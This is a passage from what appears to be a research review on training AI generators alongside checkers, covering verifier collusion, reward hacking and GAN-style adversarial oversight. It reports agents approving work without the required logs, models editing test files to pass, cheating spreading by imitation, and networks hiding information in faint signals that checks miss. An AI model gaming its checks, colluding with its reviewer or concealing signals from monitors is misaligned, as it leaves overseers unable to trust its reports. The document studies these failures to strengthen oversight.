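To see why this pays, suppose that the model solves 20% of problems, judges 70% of its programs correctly, and earns 1 for each correct judgment. Honest play then earns an average of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If the model writes only empty programs, it earns nothing for writing them but judges every one correctly, for a total of 1.0. With a solve rate $s$, a verification accuracy $a$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the verification reward, empty programs earn more when

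$$s<\lambda(1-a).$$

With equal weights, this happens whenever the solve rate is below the verifier's error rate. Halving the weight on verification makes honest play the better strategy in this example (0.55 against 0.5), but empty programs become the better strategy again if the solve rate drops to 10%.

This exploit depends on the generator and verifier sharing weights. By writing empty programs, the model loses 0.2 as a generator but gains 0.3 as a verifier, so it can gain overall. A separate generator would have no incentive to write them, because it would only incur the loss. The verifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because all its verdicts are correct.

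Training won't necessarily reach the higher total. In this method, the update to a program's text depends only on that program's test results, so the verifier's gains can affect how the model writes programs only through the shared weights. Singh and colleagues describe the loop but don't report how often it occurs. They do give evidence that bad behavior learned in one role can harm performance in the other. A verifier can guarantee itself a reward of 0.5 by scoring every program 0.5, so they rewarded it only for scores within 0.2 of the truth. When they left this rule out of a variant that scored programs one at a time, the model also became much worse at writing programs.

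To prevent this loop, they train the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. A model that writes only empty programs then gets no reward in either role. With both protections in place, the model's first-attempt solve rate on three benchmarks was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs, so it evidently didn't fall into the loop.

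The remedy still rewards the model for making its failures obvious. If the model solves the same 20% of problems and leaves its other answers empty, its reward for writing programs stays the same and its verification reward rises. This might even help users, who would no longer receive plausible but wrong programs. But the verifier would not be trained to catch such programs, and it would probably do badly on ones from another generator.

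### Approving work without checking it

Agents can also learn a joint strategy from their own notes, with no change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent completes a task, such as analyzing code or searching data, and then reviews the other's work. An agent may accept the work only if it has received the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. These logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule always requires a rejection.

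After each episode, the game gives both agents 10 points for every verdict that matched the actual quality of the work. The untrained agents complete about 87% of their tasks correctly, so accepting without the log earns each agent an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting earns 1.3. The feedback is accurate, but it rewards agents for breaking the rule. By the fourth episode, one agent had noted, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted the work without the log.

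With the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of episodes. The rates for ten models in the original study ranged from 14% to 85% on the same tasks. Being good at the tasks did not ensure a low rate, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task success and a rate of 82%.

This meets the payoff definition of collusion, but the agents don't need each other's cooperation, because accepting raises an agent's reward no matter what the other does. When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one trained to follow the rule, the untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, about as often as it did with an untrained partner (72.5%). Each agent is therefore gaming its own reward as a checker, and its partner also benefits under the scoring rule.

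An obvious fix is to penalize agents for accepting bad work, but the penalty has to grow as agents improve. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and $-(1+h)$ if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting without evidence earns more on average whenever

$$h<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.87$, the extra penalty $h$ has to exceed about 11. At $p=0.99$, it has to exceed 196.

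PROVE's training reward avoids this by depending on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Rejecting is always better without the log, however competent the other agent is, but with the log a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check. A simple text comparison checks whether the log arrived, so neither agent can earn the reward by persuading a judge. Luo and colleagues also rewarded each agent for completing its own task, because the same weights do the work and the reviewing. Task success was 80.8% in a shorter run without this extra reward, compared with 86.7% with it.

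After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, and task success was practically unchanged. They still got feedback from the game that most of their rejections were wrong, and they sometimes wrote notes that loosened the rule. But after writing such a note, they accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72% before training.

The fall from 65% to 1% comes from a setting where the right answer is always to reject, so it shows that the agents follow the rule under pressure but is weak evidence of how well they check. When Luo and colleagues allowed agents to send the whole log, acceptances without the complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33% of verdicts. In some of these cases the log was complete but in a slightly different format, which the text comparison counts as incomplete. Once the full log had arrived, the trained agents accepted about as often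 as before training (92%), so they hadn't learned to reject everything.

### Cheating by imitation

Cheating can spread through a team of agents even when the checker rejects nearly all of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the workers cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected.

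This is imitation rather than collusion, because the reviewer gained nothing from the cheats and kept rejecting them. Some of the 34% might have cheated anyway. In an earlier experiment, 33% of agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, before they had seen any teammate's work. A comparison that changed only the record gives stronger evidence of imitation. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

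Changing the reviewer's reward would have done little here, because the reviewer was already right. A warning from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule worked better, reducing the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. The warning worked less well once the cheat had been accepted in the record, with 82% of agents then cheating despite it.

### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

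*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published as a journal article in 1986) presents an economic model of collusion in which a supervisor takes bribes. An agent works for a principal and knows something the principal doesn't, such as how easy the job is. If the job is easy but the principal believes it is hard, the principal pays the agent more than the job requires. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the job is easy, and can hide this evidence but not forge it. The agent gains from bribing the supervisor to hide it whenever the bribe is less than the pay the agent would lose if the principal saw the evidence.

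Suppose hiding the evidence is worth 10 to the agent, and a bribe loses a fifth of its value because the agent has to pay it secretly. The supervisor can then get at most 8 for keeping quiet. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least 8 for each report. The report saves the principal 10, so the net benefit of supervision falls from 10 to 2. If bribes lost none of their value, the reward would have to be 10 and the principal would gain nothing from the report. The principal could instead reduce what the agent stands to gain from hiding evidence, but this often weakens the incentives that make the agent work well.

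AI models don't need money for such an arrangement. In the empty solution loop, the generator and verifier share weights, so the verifier's gain counts in full against the generator's loss, like a bribe that keeps all its value when it changes hands. In the log game, the scoring rule rewards both agents for every blind acceptance that turns out to be right. A developer can therefore look for bribes by asking how a gain to the checker could reach the generator, or the reverse.

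Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend this model to distinguish a supervisor who misreports what it found from one who takes payment to stop looking. The log game is closer to the second case, since the agents give verdicts on work they haven't examined. Comparing a checker's reports with its findings would reveal only misreporting, because a checker that never looked has no findings to compare.

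### Photographs hidden in maps

Two networks can also satisfy a check by passing information in a form the check doesn't examine. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in a system trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the translating networks to produce realistic images. The translating networks also share a penalty for any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction.

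The second network thus checks the first, since a map that leaves out streets and buildings should be hard to turn back into the right photograph. But many photographs, with different roof colors and tree positions, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map can't contain enough information for an exact reconstruction. The reconstructions were nevertheless nearly identical to the originals. One reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid gray.

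The missing details were in a signal too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps, variation appeared in areas that had looked uniform. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighboring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in very fine variations, separate from the visible map.

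Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network drew both trees. The signal was systematic enough for them to combine parts of it.

This doesn't require any intention to hide information, because the shared penalty falls with any trace that helps the second network reconstruct the photograph, and with any improvement in reading such traces. The discriminators discourage only the traces they can detect. As training continued, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. They interpret this as the second network cooperating by becoming more sensitive to faint signals.

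The noise test could be adapted to language models by rewording the generator's answer before the checker reads it. The checker's verdict should usually stay the same if it was based on the answer's meaning, and change if it depended on a signal in the wording. This test would miss signals in the content, such as the choice of one example over another.

### Errors that look like agreement

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so measuring correlated errors requires a correction for chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

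$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the actual share is 94%, $k$ is about 0.67. On yes-or-no questions, the checker then makes the same mistake as the generator in seven of every ten cases where the generator is wrong, and can catch only the other three. An equally accurate checker with independent errors would catch nine.

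Goel and colleagues extend this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

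A verifier may also approve the generator's errors because it is too lenient with every model's answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models judge answers already known to be wrong, without being told which model wrote them. The analysis controls for how lenient each verifier is and how easily each model's errors pass, then tests whether verifiers are more likely to accept their own errors. If they are, the cause could be shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer.

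Running such a test before and after joint training could help distinguish correlated errors from collusion. Errors that come from shared training data should already be present before joint training. If the checker becomes more lenient only toward its training partner, and both models' rewards rise, collusion is more likely.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The most direct safeguard against collusion is to make the checker's gain always the generator's loss, so that no strategy can raise both rewards. But a checker rewarded for finding faults still can't report faults it doesn't detect, so correlated errors remain. It may also report faults that don't exist unless something verifies its reports. And the rewards must be opposed for every pair of models that could cooperate. In CycleGAN, the discriminators' objectives opposed those of the translating networks, but the two translating networks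 shared a penalty and cooperated to reduce it.

If the generator and checker have separate weights, a gain in one role can't make up for a loss in the other. This would remove the incentive for empty programs in the worked example. Separate weights don't help if the reward rule itself rewards both sides, as happened with CycleGAN's translating networks. Two separately trained copies of the same original model can also keep many of the same errors.

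Choosing a checker from a different model family reduces this overlap, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this trend continues as models improve, a checker from a different developer will be less and less likely to make independent errors.

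Even systems of different kinds may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may come from conventions that the human raters never stated, and changing the model would not remove such errors.

Adding a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A smaller model from another developer did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The mixed pair also missed 43% of the errors, even though its reviewers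 had no shared reward to distort their verdicts.

Ground-truth checks are the only one of these safeguards that can expose both a joint strategy and correlated errors, because the answer comes from outside both models. How well they work depends on what they measure. In the log game, agents learned to stop checking because they received accurate information about whether the work was correct. PROVE's reward instead verifies that the evidence arrived, though it can't show that the agent read it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover rules where evaluating the evidence requires judgment, which probably includes most reviews of writing or research.

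The other limit is the resources that checking takes. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), random ground-truth audits require few resources but are shallow; using several verifiers reduces shared blind spots much more but needs a separate call to each one for every question. If 2% of approved answers are bad and a developer audits 10 of them at random, the chance of finding any bad ones is about 18%. Auditing 1,000 would turn up about 20, enough to estimate the overall error rate, but may easily miss a rare signal that the generator and checker have learned to use.

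## What generative adversarial networks show

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator takes in real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Researchers have studied GANs since 2014, so they are the longest-running example of training a generator and a checker together. Training rewards the generator when the discriminator errs, which does little to encourage collusion between them, but training can still go wrong in several ways.

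### The objective and its guarantee

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their objective is

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real, and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from random input $z$. The discriminator raises $V$ by rating real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator lowers $V$ by making images that the discriminator rates as real.

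Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the generator's images. If the generator stays fixed, the best discriminator chooses, for each image, the value $y$ that maximizes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log y+p_g(x)\log(1-y)$. The solution is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

An image that is three times as likely under the data as under the generator therefore gets 0.75. Substituting this discriminator into the objective gives

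$$\max_D V(D,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Against the ideal discriminator, a generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image. The main attraction of training the judge too is that the highest reward here goes to a generator that achieves the true goal, whereas with a fixed judge it can go to one that gets nothing right.

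The convergence guarantee requires the discriminator to reach its optimum after every generator update, and it assumes that updates change the generator's distribution directly. In real networks, training adjusts the weights instead, so the guarantee doesn't apply, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out. Training the discriminator to its optimum each time would also take far too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one discriminator update and one generator update.

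When the discriminator is not optimal, $V$ gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Lowering $V$ therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller divergence, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022). In the extreme case, a discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every image gives $V=-\log 4$, the score of a perfect generator, however bad the generated images are.

### Cycling

Two numbers are enough to show how training can fail to settle. Let the generator control $\theta$ and the discriminator control $\psi$, with $V=\theta\psi$. The generator tries to lower $V$, the discriminator tries to raise it, and the equilibrium is at $\theta=\psi=0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, their new positions are

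$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\psi,\qquad \psi'=\psi+\eta\theta,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$\theta'^2+\psi'^2=(1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta=0.1$ the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times its starting value, and the pair has circled the equilibrium more than one and a half times.

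Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that taking turns keeps the players within a bounded distance of equilibrium but doesn't bring them to it. The average position over a run of alternating steps does converge. Another remedy is extrapolation, in which both players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and apply it from where they started. In this example, extrapolation shrinks the distance to about 61% of its starting value after 100 steps. The same problem appears in an actual GAN with one parameter per network. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) uses that GAN to prove that GAN training without extra penalties need not converge.

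A code generator and its reviewer might go through the following cycle. The generator adds false comments claiming that its code is safe, and the reviewer learns to penalize them. The generator then drops the comments and pads its code with trivial tests. The reviewer learns to discount the tests, but its training data no longer contains false comments, so it gradually stops penalizing them, and the generator starts adding them again without having improved the code.

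Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, stabilized training with two penalties on the discriminator, one for scores that change steeply around real images and one for scores that change steeply around generated images. The idea is that once the generator matches the data, a flat discriminator won't push it away again. They proved that either penalty alone makes training with their loss converge if it starts close enough to equilibrium, but a new generator starts far from it. When they used only the real-image penalty, training diverged early, and it took both penalties to make it stable.

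### Too strong or too weak

A discriminator can also be too good for the generator to learn from. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes a dilemma in which a poor discriminator gives inaccurate feedback and an excellent one gives hardly any. Suppose the discriminator rates a generated image $D=0.001$, computed from an internal score $s$ as $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of the generator's objective, $\log(1-D)$, with respect to $s$ is $-D$, or −0.001, so even a real improvement in the image barely changes the objective.

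Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize $\log D$ instead. The derivative is then $1-D$, or 0.999, about a thousand times as large. But *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that this change replaces vanishing gradients with very unstable updates. The paper also reports an experiment on the original objective, in which a generator was frozen and a new discriminator was trained against it. After 4,000 steps, the gradient reaching the generator had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

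If the discriminator is updated too rarely, the generator can map many random inputs to the same output, which Goodfellow and colleagues call "the Helvetica scenario". This is a form of the failure that occurs when the judge is fixed.

An overly strong discriminator would probably make a language model's learning noisy rather than stop it. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't flow from the discriminator into the generator, and developers use the discriminator's score as a reward instead. GRPO rescales these rewards, so even the difference between scores of 0.001 and 0.002 would produce full-sized updates.

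### Limited capacity

Even a discriminator that has finished learning may be too small to notice what is missing. Imagine a generator that outputs only $m$ fixed images, drawn at random from the real distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove that, with high probability, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can tell this generator from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ on the training objective if

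$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta$ bounds the values in the objective, and $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how quickly the discriminator's output and the objective can change. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, $m$ is $p/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the discriminator's size roughly doubles the number of images the generator needs, while the number of possible faces is practically unlimited.

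This is because a network of bounded size can represent only so many meaningfully different ways of scoring images. With enough images, the average score under every one of these scoring methods comes close to its average over the whole distribution. More training data for the discriminator doesn't help, because the limit is its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when a discriminator can't find a difference, the generator may be excellent or the discriminator may be too weak. The discriminators in CycleGAN were too weak to detect the photographs hidden in maps.

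The theorem shows that such a generator can exist, but not that training finds one. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) investigated this using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, because there are 253 pairs. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for near-duplicates.

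When a standard GAN was trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 of its images contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests it could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces (400²), while its training set had over 200,000 images. Another design, ALI, produced duplicates that often only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests up to a million distinct faces. The first generator wasn't just memorizing, because its duplicates didn't match the closest training images. In a rough test, diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, much as the theory suggests.

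The test can't distinguish a generator that produces only a small set of images from one that produces a large set but repeats a few far too often, which is a different defect. For example, if a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time. The test also depends on people recognizing duplicates, so it worked poorly on blurry images.

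Diversity depends on the loss function as well as on size. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues trained small networks on data with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The generator produced 693 kinds with the classic loss and both penalties, and all 1,000 with a loss that compares each generated image with a real one. The classic loss only requires the discriminator to separate real images from fake ones, so a generator can score well by moving all its images just across a single boundary. Comparing the images in pairs prevents this.

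### Discriminators as rewards for language models

A discriminator can act as a learned reward model. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the connection, which Finn and colleagues worked out in 2016. They write the discriminator as

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of actions, $q(\tau)$ its probability under the generator, $R$ the reward and $Z$ a normalizing constant. This is the optimal GAN discriminator with $e^R/Z$ in place of the data distribution. Training it to recognize an expert's behavior therefore also trains a reward that is high for whatever the expert tends to do.

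Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded it mainly for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords. They then added a discriminator that learned to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and also rewarded the model for sequences the discriminator rated as realistic. On test melodies, adding the discriminator raised a score for the number of distinct chord patterns from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs. The share of time that the melody note belonged to the current chord also rose, from 47.6% to 49.7%.

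Twelve musicians rated the new model higher than an earlier system for adapting quickly and for giving them control. However, the earlier system had also trained on less data and without a term that encourages variety, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect. The discriminator wasn't sufficient on its own. When Wu and colleagues removed the fixed penalties for breaking musical and formatting rules, the model learned to exploit the remaining rewards with invalid sequences. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward also lowered harmony to 45.6%.

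In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a task reward by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer came from a set of demonstrations. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also earn the task reward by editing the test file. Without the discriminator, it cheated in over 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator, it cheated in 1%, and the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when training used the untampered tests.

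This result is better than GAN theory predicts, because 10% of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated. If half of the model's passing answers cheat, an optimal discriminator rates a cheat 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest answer 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, which discourages cheating. But if only 1% of its passing answers cheat, the ratings are 0.91 for a cheat and 0.48 for an honest answer, so the reward pushes cheating back up toward 10%. The real discriminator may have learned a cruder rule, such as distrusting any edited test. A discriminator that learned the demonstrations more accurately might have preserved their cheating.

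On a bug-fixing task, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. In story writing, when a model was trained only to beat human stories in a judge's comparisons, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator kept the stories more varied but slightly lowered the win rate. When it read the full stories, though, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues reduced the instability by showing the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead, though they say some instability remained.

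**Reasoning.** In the next two cases, the trained checker is itself useful to developers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, against a generator trained to turn correct steps into incorrect ones that the reward model would accept. The generator received 1 for an incorrect step that the reward model accepted, 0 for one that it rejected, and −1 if the step was still correct. The reward model received 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

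When the reward model guided other models' solutions, their reported accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest competing reward model. Averaging the published scores for each of the four solver models in the main comparison gives smaller gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points over a competitor called ReST-MCTS. Those gains came entirely from less familiar problems, which fits the idea that a changing opponent exposes a checker to a wider range of errors. On the benchmark most like the training data, the new reward model did no better than ReST-MCTS. The solvers only chose among up to five candidates per step, so this isn't evidence that the reward model would remain reliable if a generator trained against it.

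In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from expert reasoning. Labeling only expert text as good and the model's text as bad would teach the discriminator to recognize style. They therefore also labeled the model's reasoning as good if it reached the expert's answer, and labeled corrupted expert reasoning as bad. When the best version of the reward was chosen for each case, training with it beat direct imitation of the experts in seven of nine comparisons. The choice of version mattered a lot. On grade-school math, one Qwen model scored 85.8% with a single score at the end of each solution, 38.4% with a score for every token, and 70.1% with imitation.

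These systems rely on several stabilizers, many of them responses to problems that GAN researchers had already met:

| Problem | Stabilizer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator is too weak at first | Warm-up | 250 steps of discriminator training before the reasoning model starts to learn |
| The discriminator gets too far ahead | Gated updates and softened labels | In music, after a 200-step warm-up, the discriminator updates only when its recent realism rewards are high enough |
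| The checker forgets old errors | Replay buffer | The process reward model trains on errors from current and past generators |
| One update changes a model too much | Clipping, and penalties for leaving the starting point | Music and process reward models |
| The two models circle each other | Gradient steps that take the previous gradient into account | Process reward models |
| The discriminator learns a superficial cue | Restricting or rebalancing what it sees | Story descriptions, and the relabeled reasoning |

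The gate in the music system was strict, corresponding to the discriminator rating the model's chords about 63% likely to be real. The discriminator was updated only 67 times over 1,000 updates to the model. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game converges under certain penalties, but the proof concerns the models' output probabilities. They don't claim that training the weights finds the equilibrium, so the gap between theory and practice in the original GAN remains.

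### How far the analogy goes

A GAN discriminator always has real data to compare with. The training program knows whether each image came from the data or the generator, so it can label every image correctly without extra work. For an overseer of mathematical proofs, somebody has to supply the information about which proofs are correct. In the process reward experiment, a program labeled steps by comparing their numbers, terms and order of operations with a reference solution. A valid step that takes a different route could fail this comparison, and the reward model would then score higher in training for rejecting it.

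Demonstrations provide real data for language models too, but they show what people or other models wrote, not necessarily what is correct. When Damani and colleagues trained the bug-fixing model on the discriminator's reward alone, it made small, human-looking edits and its accuracy didn't improve. The formula for the optimal discriminator also implies that a generator can get low ratings for surpassing its demonstrators. If no human would write a particular correct fix, $p_{\text{data}}$ is close to zero, and so is the rating. Developers can avoid this by giving the discriminator only features such as the size of an edit, but then they have to know which features matter.

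GAN training also succeeds when the discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real. At equilibrium it outputs 1/2 for everything the generator makes, and developers usually discard it once the generator is good enough. An overseer has to stay reliable after training, including on outputs from later models, so even a successful GAN doesn't produce a checker suitable for oversight.

The failures of GANs therefore carry over to overseers more readily than their guarantee does. Cycling, imbalance and limited capacity can occur whatever the source of the labels, and an overseer may have these problems while also learning from worse labels. The guarantee requires real examples of the goal and a discriminator that is always optimal.

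Developers can remove one of these differences by changing what the generator is rewarded for. Juneja and colleagues penalize it for writing correct steps, so it can't win by matching the truth, and the reward model always has errors to detect. The reward model is worth keeping after training, but the developer needs a separate model to solve the problems because the generator has learned to write convincing errors.

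## Prover-verifier games: training a checker against a deceptive prover

In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover learns to write wrong answers that fool a verifier, and the verifier then trains on those answers. Each wrong answer the verifier accepts reveals a weakness that further training can fix. In most versions the prover also learns to write correct answers that the verifier can confirm, so developers get both a model that solves problems and one that checks solutions.

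Prover-verifier games come from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a weak but trusted verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. For example, a prover might claim that a program opens files outside `/safedir`. The prover names a path, such as `/safedir_old/passwords`, and the verifier runs the program on that path and accepts the claim if it opens a file outside `/safedir`. This verifier is complete, because every program with the flaw has a path that reveals it, and sound, because no path makes a secure program open such a file. A verifier that rejects every claim is also sound, but it isn't complete.

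Soundness is a much stronger requirement than high static accuracy. It has to hold against every prover, including one trained against this particular verifier.

### Who commits first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out when such a game produces a complete and sound verifier. In their version, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes". Their interests coincide when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". What they learn depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. That player, called the Stackelberg leader, chooses its strategy in anticipation of the follower's best response.

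Suppose a claim is true half the time. The prover can send a proof if the claim is true, a refutation if it is false, or a blank message in either case. The verifier sees only the message and gives a probability, between 1% and 99%, that the claim is true. The prover's loss is $-\log_2$ of that probability, which is about 0.01 at 99%, 1 at 50% and 6.64 at 1%. Its average losses are:

| Prover's strategy | Verifier commits first | Prover commits first |
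|---|---|---|
| Send a proof or refutation, whichever is true | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always send a blank message | 6.64 | 1.00 |

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to assigning a claim a 99% probability of being true when the prover sends a proof, and 1% otherwise. The prover then loses by withholding a proof, and nothing it sends helps with a false claim. The verifier shouldn't trust blank messages, because the prover would send them for false claims too.

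If the prover leads, the verifier adapts to its messages. Honest messages let the verifier reject false claims confidently, which lowers the prover's payoff more than confident acceptance of true claims raises it. The prover does better by always sending a blank message, which the verifier can only ignore and answer 50%. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. The failure depends on the logarithm in the loss. If the prover's reward were the verifier's stated probability, both strategies would average 50%, and the prover would have no reason to prefer either.

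Anil and colleagues also varied when the models learn which problem they face, which gives eight possible orders of play:

| Order of play | Number of orders | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the problem | 2 | Always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the problem | 1 | Can be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
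| The prover commits, then the verifier, and then both see the problem | 1 | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The verifier sees the problem before committing | 4 | The verifier picks whichever constant answer is right for that problem and never learns to check |

Training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues had the two models take turns updating. They then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it to test whether the verifier would stay sound. In one task, each image contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could see only parts of the image, and the prover always wanted it to answer "blue". The prover learned to send the location of a blue plus or, if there was none, of the most convincing patch it could find. The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones, even when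 the researchers optimized the messages directly. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims. The published tables label these rejection rates as precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The results for this task come from the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that did best on this same test, so they somewhat overstate the verifier's performance.

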